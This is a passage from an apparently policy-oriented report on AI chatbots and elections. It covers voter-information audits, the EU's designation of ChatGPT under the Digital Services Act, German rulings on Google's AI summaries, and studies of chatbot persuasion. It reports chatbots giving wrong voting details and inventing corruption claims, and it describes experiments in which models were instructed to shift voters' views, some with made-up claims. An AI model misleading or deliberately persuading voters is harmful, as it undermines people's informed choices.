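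Most of the difference came from omissions. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose only from 12% to 18%, but Spanish speakers more often got a correct basic answer without the exceptions or deadlines they needed to act on it. This may be partly because the models don't always search the web. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. When the services in IFPG's test cited an official source in a Spanish answer, only 15% of the links led to a page in Spanish.

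Article 34 of the DSA would require a designated company to consider such a gap, but in the US, ISD can only recommend that companies close it.

### The sponsor's choice of questions

Some of IFPG's prompts repeated the main attacks on Democratic candidates in ten of the most important races. Gardner doesn't mention a matching set of attacks on Republicans. Her announcement doesn't describe IFPG's political ties, but the choice of prompts suggests a particular interest in how Democrats fare.

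Citations did shift on the attack questions. The share going to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, while the share going to local news rose to 31%. The share going to partisan outlets also rose, but only to 8.3%. Gardner plausibly attributes the shift to the questions rather than the choice of service. But without the same test on Republicans, the results cannot show whether chatbots handle attacks on the two parties differently. Dewey Digital could have checked this by writing an equivalent prompt about the Republican in each of the ten races.

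The sponsor's leanings matter much less for the 13.9% figure, because a registration deadline is the same for supporters of both parties and anyone with the answers could check them against a state website. The "misleading claim" category is more exposed to bias, because graders may disagree about whether a description of a candidate's record is misleading. Including this category raises the overall share of faulty answers from 5.1% to 10.9%. IFPG could remove most of the doubt by publishing the answers with their grades.

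Dewey Digital may also have a commercial interest in stressing how much chatbots matter, because its head, Tim Chambers, hopes the data will help people prepare "AI strategies". The Post has ties to AI companies too. It discloses partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman. It still reported that Amazon's Alexa+ was among the worst performers.

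### What OpenAI and Anthropic replied

In the replies that Schaul and Duncan quote, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputes the Post's figures. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them, and that ChatGPT's search function shows sources clearly so people can judge them. Anthropic said it had tested its models under pressure and strengthened their safeguards. Both pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonpartisan group that supplies voting information.

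OpenAI's point about sources is weak for this kind of question. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district and cited a website that gave the same wrong district, so a voter who followed the link would not have caught the error. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated, and the man who runs it told the Post he was surprised ChatGPT had cited it.

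OpenAI and Amazon both appeared to change how their chatbots respond to requests for voter guides after the Post contacted them, and Amazon said it had paused the function on Alexa. These changes came faster than any known result of the Commission's inquiry into Bing. But correcting errors this way depends on a newspaper checking thousands of addresses shortly before an election, and it comes too late for anyone who has already relied on a wrong guide.

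The partnerships should be tested more fairly than they have been. Anthropic said its partnership brings official voting information for each state into conversations in the Claude app. That information could correct a registration deadline but might not identify the House candidates for a particular address, which the Post asked for. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that they tested in June, perhaps before the partnerships had taken full effect. They also tested every model except Meta's through the developer interface, where a feature of the Claude app might not be available.

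In IFPG's October sample, one in three of Claude's answers about voting logistics, the subject the partnership covers, was wrong or outdated. If Dewey Digital used the app after Anthropic had added the new information, the partnership was not working well. If it used the developer interface, the result shows little about what Claude's users read. AlgorithmWatch and Google had the same dispute over Gemini in 2024. IFPG could settle this one by publishing how Dewey Digital collected the answers.

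ISD's researchers want US lawmakers to make companies assess risks to democratic participation and to encourage them to share data with outside researchers. Articles 34 and 40 of the DSA already contain versions of both measures for designated services.

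## The designation of ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, together with the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox. Its press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), explains the legal reasoning on ChatGPT in two sentences. The Commission describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", and therefore as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

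The full decision is not public. ChatGPT's entry on the European Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November, is marked "decision not yet available". The wait could be long, because the list has the same note for Temu, a shopping platform designated in May 2024. Most of the lawyers outside OpenAI and the Commission who are debating the decision have therefore probably not read it.

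### Users, duties and supervisors

The Commission relied on OpenAI's own user figures for ChatGPT's search function, which had risen quickly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million monthly users as of October 2024, the month the function launched, and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. OpenAI's next two half-yearly figures were 120.4 million and 159.1 million. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission used the 159.1 million figure, which covers the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives 185.6 million for the six months to September, more than four times the threshold.

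OpenAI first reported a figure above 45 million in October 2025, so the Commission took about ten months to act. It had aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. Even a first-quarter designation would have been too late for the Hungarian election on 12 April, because the duties only apply after four months.

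OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by January 2027, and the Commission's announcement lists elections among the risks it must cover. The public will probably wait much longer to read the assessment. The first designated services published their reports about fifteen months after their duties began. On the same schedule, OpenAI would publish its first report around April 2028, a year after the French presidential election.

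Some duties written for search engines and social networks will be new to a chatbot. In August 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to European users of ChatGPT's free and Go plans, choosing them at first by conversation topic, general location and device. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) explains that designated services must keep a public archive of their advertisements, including who paid for each one and how it was targeted. Researchers could use the archive to look for advertisers who target conversations about an election.

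Designated services must also offer at least one version of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling. In *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published by Il Sole 24 Ore, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University asks when a chatbot contains a recommender system. If a chatbot that draws on a user's earlier conversations counts as having one, OpenAI might have to offer a mode that ignores those conversations. This would remove one reason two voters can get different answers to the same question.

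The Commission supervises these duties in cooperation with Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's EU company is based in Dublin. ChatGPT already had to follow the DSA's general rules for search engines. The designation adds the stricter duties and lets the Commission investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system". Enforcement can take years. The Commission fined Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment in May 2026, about two years after designating it.

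By 6 November the Commission had recorded no information requests to OpenAI or proceedings against it. OpenAI does not appear to have challenged the designation in court, and the usual time limit, two months and ten days from notification, ran out in November. OpenAI had already partly accepted the search engine label. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that in its transparency reports, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024.

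Being a search engine also has advantages for OpenAI. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share search data with rivals under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies. According to Search Engine Journal, chatbots with search functions can qualify for the data if they meet that law's definition of a search engine. A company that wanted the data would find it awkward to argue in court that its chatbot is not one.

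No other standalone chatbot is on the Commission's list. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026), a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, advises any company whose service has retrieval or recommendation features and many EU users to start preparing now. Outsiders can't easily tell which chatbots are close to the threshold. The DSA requires only platforms and search engines to publish user numbers, and each company first decides for itself whether its chatbot counts as one of these. The Commission can ask for the figures, but a company that thinks its chatbot is neither a platform nor a search engine might not volunteer them.

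### Testing ChatGPT against Article 3(j)

ChatGPT meets most parts of the DSA's definition of an online search engine, in Article 3(j), when it searches the web, and fewer when it answers without searching.

| Words of Article 3(j) | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| "intermediary service" | Disputed | Disputed, with a weaker case |
| "searches of, in principle, all websites" | Met | Not met on an ordinary reading |
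| "a query on any subject" | Met | Met |
| "results in any format" | Met, if a written summary is a result | Doubtful, because the answer comes from no identifiable page |

The words "in principle" in Article 3(j)'s definition of a search engine matter because website owners can keep their pages out of ChatGPT's search. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that Google doesn't cover everything either, citing an estimate that it indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. ChatGPT also gets many of its results from outside search companies, but Article 3(j) does not require a search engine to build its own index. Indexing comes up only in Article 3(q), the rule for counting users.

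The Commission's best textual support for designating ChatGPT is the phrase "in any format" in the DSA's definition of a search engine, which covers services that return results "in any format". Google and Bing both put generated summaries above their links and are still search engines. If a summary could not count as a result, Google could fall outside the definition by dropping the links.

Supporters of the designation also point to what people use ChatGPT for. *Searching for Answers*, a February 2026 Verfassungsblog essay by Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi, argues that the DSA is about risk, so a service that does a search engine's job should have a search engine's duties. They cite as precedent the Commission's decision to fine X, in which the Commission looked at substance rather than formal labels to decide who counted as the "provider". At the time of writing,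 no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI.

The essay also cites a finding by the company TollBit that people click through to websites 95.7% less often from chatbots than from traditional search. This is worrying for elections because a voter who gets a wrong deadline from a chatbot is unlikely to come across the right one on another page. The lower click-through rate is a reason to regulate chatbots, but it does not establish that a definition from 2022 covers them.

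Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even without web access. They cite research in which simple mathematical operations on a model's internal representations recovered many of the facts it held. On this view, the trained model serves as an index.

That stretches the definition too far. It would make a language model running on a laptop with no internet connection a search engine, even though its user could not search any websites. The Commission's announcement fits the narrower view better, since it mentions web search just before concluding that ChatGPT qualifies.

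### Custom GPTs and the platform label

Lorente and Gardhouse would have preferred the Commission to treat ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform. The DSA defines a platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations do not meet this definition because they are private unless the user shares a link, and ChatGPT has no public directory of shared conversations.

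Custom GPTs are a better fit. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build by adding their own instructions and documents, and any registered user can open the public ones. Someone could publish a custom GPT that looks like a neutral voting aid but steers people towards one party. Like a misleading post on a social network, it would have an author and be a fixed item that OpenAI could remove. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people in the EU use custom GPTs, so outsiders cannot tell whether these would pass the threshold by themselves.

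The platform label might also have helped OpenAI by limiting its liability. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the label would have brought "safe harbour", the rule that a company is not liable for what its users upload. This is probably overstated, because the DSA protects a host only for information that a user has provided. The label would have covered a custom GPT's instructions more clearly than the text ChatGPT writes, though OpenAI's lawyers could still have used it to argue against liability for both.

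### Whether a composed answer is a search result

The most serious objection to the designation is that ChatGPT may not be a neutral intermediary. Bassini notes that the law assumes intermediaries are essentially neutral towards other people's content and have no editorial responsibility for it, but a chatbot composes its own text. He sees a fine line between compiling what others have published and doing something closer to editing.

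Before the designation, Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, told Tech Policy Press for *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the law's three kinds of intermediary. Lorente and Gardhouse quote a similar 2023 argument by the law professor Philipp Hacker and colleagues that users request information from a model but hardly provide it.

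Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users do provide their questions, which ChatGPT stores so that a conversation can continue. That might make OpenAI a host of the questions, but when a voter gets the wrong polling date, the harm comes from ChatGPT's answer.

A better reply to the objection that ChatGPT doesn't fit the DSA's three categories of intermediary service is that search engines have never fitted them well either. The Council of the EU wanted to list search engines as a type of intermediary, but the final law did not. The Commission still designated Google Search and Bing in 2023. If a poor fit prevented designation, it would exclude even these two services, which the category of very large search engines was written for.

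### Two German courts on Google's summaries

German judges considered a closely related question in 2026, in cases about Google's AI Overviews. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ruled on summaries that linked two local publishing companies to scams and subscription traps (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had appeared when someone searched for a company's name with the German word for a scam, a search that Google's autocomplete suggested.

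Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, and that it could be liable only after someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the DSA's liability exemptions for hosts or search engines. It granted an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

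The judges gave three reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). AI Overviews use their own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and the victims would otherwise have had no legal remedy. On the second reason, TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* adds that the top search result was a law firm's warning about another business and did not mention the publishers.

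Google also argued that there was no longer any risk of repetition because the summary had since changed, but the court granted the injunction anyway. The 2023 retest of Bing Chat, in which invented corruption stories persisted, gives some support for the court's caution.

Four days later, a Berlin regional court took the opposite view of Google's AI Overviews. A perfume company had objected to summaries that named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the judges called the feature a "new search result format" over which Google had no "decisive influence". They thought an average user would understand that the text was gathered from other websites.

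The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, a law firm's comparison, describes the Berlin case as a trademark and unfair competition dispute, whereas the Munich publishers complained of false statements about themselves. The Berlin summaries also repeated information already on other sites, while the Munich summaries added new claims.

The same distinction would apply to election errors. OpenAI could use the Berlin reasoning when ChatGPT copies an error from an unreliable website, as it did when it gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Georgia. The Munich reasoning fits cases where a chatbot invents a corruption scandal about a candidate. Both courts are regional, and neither decision binds judges in other member states, so the law on liability is far from settled.

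### A lost shield and a surviving duty

If a generated answer is the company's own content, OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a publisher rather than an intermediary, and that the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 therefore do not apply. The Munich judgment gives this argument some force, because the DSA's exemptions and its risk duties both depend on the service being an intermediary.

But the court did not go that far. It described Google as the operator of a search engine and held it liable for one feature, and Google Search, which includes AI Overviews, remains a designated service. The DSA's recitals also treat liability as separate from the duties of care, so a company can lose its protection from liability and still owe those duties. Article 34 covers risks from the "design or functioning" of a service, and it is easier to attribute false summaries to a system's design when the system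 writes them than when it passes on false statements from others.

The Munich judgment therefore weakens the liability shield much more than it weakens the designation. It also makes it hard for companies such as OpenAI to contest both the designation and liability, because saying that ChatGPT's answers are just search results supports the designation, while saying that they are OpenAI's own text makes the company easier to sue.

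The risk duties matter more to voters than liability does. A candidate whom a chatbot falsely accused of corruption might sue on the Munich reasoning, but a wrong registration deadline does not defame anyone. A voter who missed the deadline because of the error would also have to prove what the chatbot had answered.

### Answers without a web search

The press release calls ChatGPT a hybrid service but does not explain which parts the new duties cover. According to MLex, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission in February 2026 whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether splitting them would leave gaps. The published reasoning answers neither question.

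Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stan writes that the DSA should now cover a request for the names of local candidates but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. That would exclude the kind of question on which chatbots did worst in the Dutch and Hungarian tests.

Earlier designations do not make clear whether the risk assessment must cover every part of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the ChatGPT decision does not appear to separate the chatbot's functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated because of its social network rather than its messaging. PPC Land adds the example of WhatsApp, designated in January 2026 because of its Channels feature. These cases show that one qualifying part can be enough for a designation.

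Zalando, an online clothes shop, is a closer parallel. It sells its own stock alongside other companies' goods, and only the sale of other companies' goods resembles a platform. The Commission lists 74.5 million monthly users for its own retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. The second figure is below the threshold, yet Zalando is a designated platform. The Commission has evidently been willing to regulate a mixed service even when the company provides separate figures for its parts.

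Article 34 offers two ways to bring answers that ChatGPT gives without searching within its scope. One is to treat the chat function as a "related system", as Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest. The chat function shares an interface, a memory and a model with the search function, so the connection is at least as close as the one Vergnolle sees between Grok and X.

The other way does not need a separate system. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that a model's design and training affect the information it shows users, so the model behind ChatGPT belongs in an assessment of the service's design. The recitals also mention algorithms that amplify and select content, which is close to what ChatGPT does when it chooses sources.

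This argument is particularly strong for factual questions, because ChatGPT often determines automatically whether to search. Suppose a voter asks when registration closes, and ChatGPT gives last year's date from old training data because it did not search when it should have. Determining when to search is part of the search function, so OpenAI could hardly assess that function's risks to elections without considering such failures.

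If the duties applied only when ChatGPT searched, OpenAI would also have an incentive to make it search less and so reduce the company's legal exposure. The answers would probably get worse, since answers without sources were often incomplete in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test.

Voting advice is harder to include this way. When someone describes their views on taxes and pensions and asks which party to vote for, the chatbot can reply without needing any particular fact from the web. The Commission could still rely on Article 34's reference to how people use a service, since a voter may ask about candidates and then request advice in the same conversation. The Commission has a good case for including both, but OpenAI could submit an assessment limited to search and leave the Commission to argue that it should also cover advice.

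### What the AI Act adds

The DSA's duties apply to the service that people use, while the AI Act regulates OpenAI as a maker of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Makers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. For the most capable models, they must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

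| | AI Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | The model, and some uses of AI | The designated service |
| Elections | In a recital on the risks of powerful models, and in a list of high-risk uses | Named in Article 34 as a risk to assess |
| Check on the company | Documentation and model testing | Yearly risk assessment and statutory audit |
| Researchers' access to data | No equivalent right | Article 40 |
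| Supervisor of ChatGPT | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission, with Coimisiún na Meán |

The AI Act is less direct about elections. One of its recitals lists negative effects on democratic processes among the risks that powerful models can pose. A developer could take this seriously by testing whether its model can manipulate voters on a large scale, and still never check whether the model answers questions about the voting rules in Hesse correctly.

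The AI Act also classes systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence an election or how people vote. ChatGPT is a general product, so OpenAI can say it does not intend this. A chatbot built to recommend parties would come closer to meeting the definition, although its maker might reply that it informs voters and does not influence them. In June 2026, lawmakers adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply that August.

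Separate transparency rules require chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and require companies to label generated content, but neither rule requires a chatbot's answers to be correct. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that the Omnibus gave companies more time to label content but did not delay the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

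Bassini therefore argues that the designation fills a gap, because no earlier rule required a company to assess and reduce systemic risks in the application itself. Voters use the application, and it is where OpenAI decides when to search, which official links to show and what to refuse. The same model can give a good answer in one product and a bad one in another, as the dispute over Gemini's app and developer interface showed.

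Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a company whose model is part of a designated service is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties through its DSA risk assessment, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. This avoids duplicate work but makes the quality of the DSA assessment more important. If OpenAI wrote only a few general paragraphs on elections, it might try to rely on them under both laws. According to PYMNTS, law professor Joris van Hoboken has warned that the two risk frameworks do not match perfectly.

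The Omnibus makes coordination somewhat easier. It gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, power over AI systems that are built into a designated service or, like ChatGPT, are themselves one. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the new powers to 2 August 2026, four weeks before the designation. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions that remain with other authorities, including some high-risk systems. For most purposes, though, the Commission now supervises ChatGPT under both laws and can compare what OpenAI tells each team.

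### What stays uncovered

Even on a generous reading, several ways of asking a chatbot about an election remain outside the DSA's strictest duties:

- **Other standalone chatbots.** The separate apps of Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Grok have no risk duties of their own until the Commission designates them.
- **Products built on OpenAI's models.** A news site or a party can use the developer interface to make its own election chatbot. The designation is for ChatGPT, so it probably doesn't reach answers that appear in somebody else's app.
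- **Chatbots that matter in one country.** The threshold counts users across the EU. A chatbot used by everyone in Hungary and nobody elsewhere would have fewer than 10 million users, less than a quarter of the number required.
- **Chatbots that never search the web.** Without web search, a company has a strong argument that its product is not a search engine, however many people use it. It could still qualify as a platform if users published content through it.
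- **Neighbouring countries.** PPC Land notes that the DSA does not yet apply in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which adopt many EU laws.

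## What the audits prove about risk to elections

OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess how ChatGPT could harm elections. Most of the public evidence on this risk comes from outside audits, which differ considerably in what they tested and how.

| Test | Channel | Questions and answers | Grading | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, Switzerland and Germany, 2023 | Bing Chat in a browser | 867 prompts, 5,759 answers, of which 1,374 graded | Usually one coder per answer | 31% wrong | Auditors had to imagine what voters ask |
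| Democracy Reporting International, European Parliament, April 2024 | Four consumer chatbots | 10 questions in 10 languages, 400 answers | By hand, in three colours | 24% wrong or partly wrong | No repeated questions |
| AlgorithmWatch, German states, 2024 | Copilot's chatbot; developer interface for the others | 817 prompts, 598,717 answers | Categories that separate caution from evasion | 5–10% wrong for Copilot, 14% for GPT-4o | Interface results don't carry over to the apps |
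| Dutch data protection authority, 2025 | Four chatbots, channel unclear | 200 voter profiles for each of 15 parties | Whether the first choice fits the profile | PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases | Equal numbers of profiles per party, unlike real voters |
| Liberties, Hungary, 2026 | Free ChatGPT and Gemini | Five party profiles, 200 answers | Two coders | ChatGPT put Tisza first in none of ten answers to a Tisza voter (April report) | Few wordings |
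| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, US, June 2026 | Mostly the developer interface | 2,400 answers from six models | A model and seven analysts | 12% of English answers outdated or wrong, 18% of Spanish | Chose states with new or disputed rules |
| States United, US, early 2026 | ChatGPT and Google Search | 402 answers | Every claim it could check | No false claims | Mostly simple questions |
| Gardner, for IFPG, US, October 2026 | Unpublished | 151,872 answers, of which a sample graded | Unpublished | 13.9% of voting answers faulty, 5.9% could mislead | Sample size unpublished |

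Seven of the eight tests found wrong answers or poor advice. The testers worked in different countries, languages and years, so one auditor's bad method can't explain the errors. But none of these percentages measures the share of voters misled by a chatbot, and the older ones describe products companies have since replaced. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some obvious errors that earlier models made, but still give voters a less complete picture than state and local sources do.

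### From a wrong answer to a lost vote

A misleading answer about voting does harm only if somebody asks the question, believes the answer and acts on it. To change who wins, the errors would also have to hurt one side more than the other. The number of misleading answers is a simple product:

misleading answers = voters × share who ask × questions each × share of answers that could mislead

If 5% of a million voters each ask a chatbot one question, they get 50,000 answers. If 5.9% of those answers could mislead them, that is 2,950 answers.

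These two rates come from different countries and different kinds of question, so 2,950 is not an estimate for any real election. The 5% is close to Erikson's British figure for voters who had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026. The 5.9% comes from IFPG's American test and covers questions about voting logistics, such as deadlines. The example still helps show which inputs matter most.

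| Change to the example | Answers that could mislead | Who could measure this input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,950 | |
| 13% of voters ask, not 5% | 7,670 | Pollsters roughly, the company more closely |
| Each asks five questions, not one | 14,750 | Only the company |
| 1% of answers could mislead, not 5.9% | 500 | Auditors for their own questions, only the company for voters' questions |
| 13.9% could mislead, counting every faulty answer | 6,950 | As above |

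Combining the three highest values gives 90,350, about 180 times the lowest figure in the table. Even a perfect audit would only partly narrow this range, because it would measure only the error rate.

An average across chatbots can also misrepresent the risk to voters if it doesn't account for how many people use each one. In IFPG's test, Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. If nearly every voter used ChatGPT, the share of voting answers that were faulty would be closer to ChatGPT's 10% than to the overall 13.9%.

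OpenAI could count the election questions people ask ChatGPT and grade a sample of the answers, but researchers need surveys and experiments to find out whether a reader believed an answer or went to vote.

### How many voters ask

The best-known figure for Britain comes from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute that surveyed 2,499 adults just after the general election of July 2024. It found that 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about "UK current affairs or political issues" in the previous four weeks, a category that includes the election but also a lot of other news. When the researchers asked the same people which sources they had used to follow politics, only 9% chose chatbots, compared with 54% for television.

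In *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, Luxton, Frelin and colleagues asked more specific questions in the week before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026. Of their respondents, 71% had never used a chatbot for anything related to the election. About one in ten had used one to look up policies or candidates or to check a claim, and 7% had used one to help decide whom to vote for. A quarter of people aged 25 to 34 used chatbots often or very often for election information, while nearly 90% of those over 65 never did. A fault in ChatGPT's election answers would therefore affect young voters far more than old ones.

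The Dutch evidence is about what people intended to do. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that, before the October 2025 election, 10% of 1,220 people said they were likely to ask a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, and another 13% said they might. AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, extrapolates the 10% to 1.8 million citizens, which appears to be a tenth of the whole population, including children. A tenth of the roughly 13 million eligible voters would be 1.3 million, and presumably some of them never asked a chatbot.

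The Pew Research Center estimated that 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. About half of American adults use chatbots for any purpose, and about 42% of those users look up information with them, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 political questions a week, from research for Orchestra, a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's survey. Pew's 8% is about 21 million people, who at that rate would need more than 30 weeks to ask one question each, even if nobody asked about any other political subject. People may overstate their use in surveys, or the estimate may miss most of the questions. The companies could find out from their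 logs.

Many political questions also have little to do with elections. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that people asked about taxes, courts, wars and state services. Seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of what users did in these conversations. An auditor who counted all political use as election use would overstate the number of voters at risk.

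### How many believe the answer and act on it

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether people trust political information from chatbots. In the British survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 87% of those who had used chatbots for this purpose considered them accurate. In Scotland, Luxton and colleagues found that only 13% of all respondents thought such information completely or very accurate. Part of the gap arises because the British figure covers only users, and people who distrust chatbots are less likely to use them. But heavy use doesn't necessarily mean blind trust, since Scots under 35 used AI the most and were also the most likely to call it biased.

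No study in this field has tracked whether voters who were given a wrong deadline went on to miss the election. If half the people who got the 2,950 misleading answers believed them, and one in ten of those then failed to vote, about 148 people in a million would miss the election. If only one in a hundred failed to vote, the number would be about 15. These shares are guesses, and many people would learn the right date from a poster, a relative or their polling card.

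Researchers know more about whether a conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions. Two large studies published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025 examined this, but they tested deliberate persuasion rather than unintentional errors.

In the *Nature* study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal. The effect was larger among that candidate's opponents. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points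 towards her. About a third of the shift remained a month later.

Someone who moves from 10 to 13 in support of Harris on this scale will almost certainly still vote for Trump, so a three-point shift doesn't mean that three voters in a hundred changed sides. Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, but that figure measures votes, so it isn't directly comparable to a shift on this scale.

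The *Science* study was much larger and dealt with policies instead of candidates. Its preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points out of 100. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up with one model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

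The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. About 81% of the claims were accurate overall, but in the most persuasive set-ups nearly 30% were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, however. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A chatbot could therefore steer voters using only true statements, and an auditor who checked only facts would find no problem.

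These experiments differ greatly from ordinary use. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and some of the models had extra training for it. In the *Nature* study, participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds (Nature Asia, 2025). Conversations in the *Science* study lasted nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such exchanges outside a survey. Suspicion of political bias also weakens the effect, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics.

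A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with elite debaters, four of them world champions. Its result is a reason to worry about how a company or campaign could deliberately use a chatbot to persuade voters, but it is weak evidence that voters change their vote after asking ChatGPT about a rent policy. None of the audits in the table tested a chatbot instructed to persuade.

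### What voters learn, and the comparison with search

Voters also learn from chatbots, and those who don't use one may find wrong information elsewhere. The best comparison with ordinary search is an experiment that Luettgau and colleagues ran alongside their survey. In it, 1,147 people researched policy issues such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated how far they agreed with a mix of true and false statements before and after doing the research.

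Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. The researchers concluded that chatbots increased knowledge "to the same extent" as search, which is slightly stronger than their data support. Their model estimated a difference of 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible, but the range extends past that limit on both sides, so they found no difference but can't rule out a small one in either direction. Chatbot users finished about 10% faster.

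In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the same team instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter participants' existing views. Neither instruction made a clear difference to what people believed. This result conflicts less with the *Science* study than it appears to, because the trial mainly measured belief in factual statements, while the *Science* study measured agreement with policies.

The AI Security Institute concludes in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, its summary of the research, that concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That is fair for knowledge of policy issues, but the experiment did not cover registration deadlines, candidate lists or voting advice, where auditors found the most serious faults. It also used models that mostly answered from training, and a model can answer accurately about climate policy but still give last year's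 registration deadline.

Giving a chatbot a good source seems to help. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built one with access to California's official voter guide and tested it on voters around the November 2024 referendums (*BallotBot*). People who used it answered in-depth questions better than people who used the ordinary digital guide. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a test of a German voting advice chatbot, participants also tended to say they understood politics better afterwards. This evidence is weaker because they judged their own learning, and those who already liked AI reported more of it.

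In the 2024 British survey, 60% of people who had used a chatbot for political information said it did not influence whether they would vote, and about four in five of the rest said it encouraged them to. If even a few of those encouraged voted as a result, they might outnumber the 148 lost votes in the example, although people are poor judges of what influences them.

If 4% of the same 50,000 voters would have gotten misleading information from a search engine anyway, the chatbot would be responsible for only an extra 1.9%, or 950 misleading answers instead of 2,950. None of the audits in the table put its questions to people using ordinary search, so they can't show how much of the risk is new. An auditor could measure this at modest cost by asking a few hundred volunteers to find a registration deadline, half with a chatbot and half with a search engine with AI summaries turned off.

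### Whether the errors lean one way

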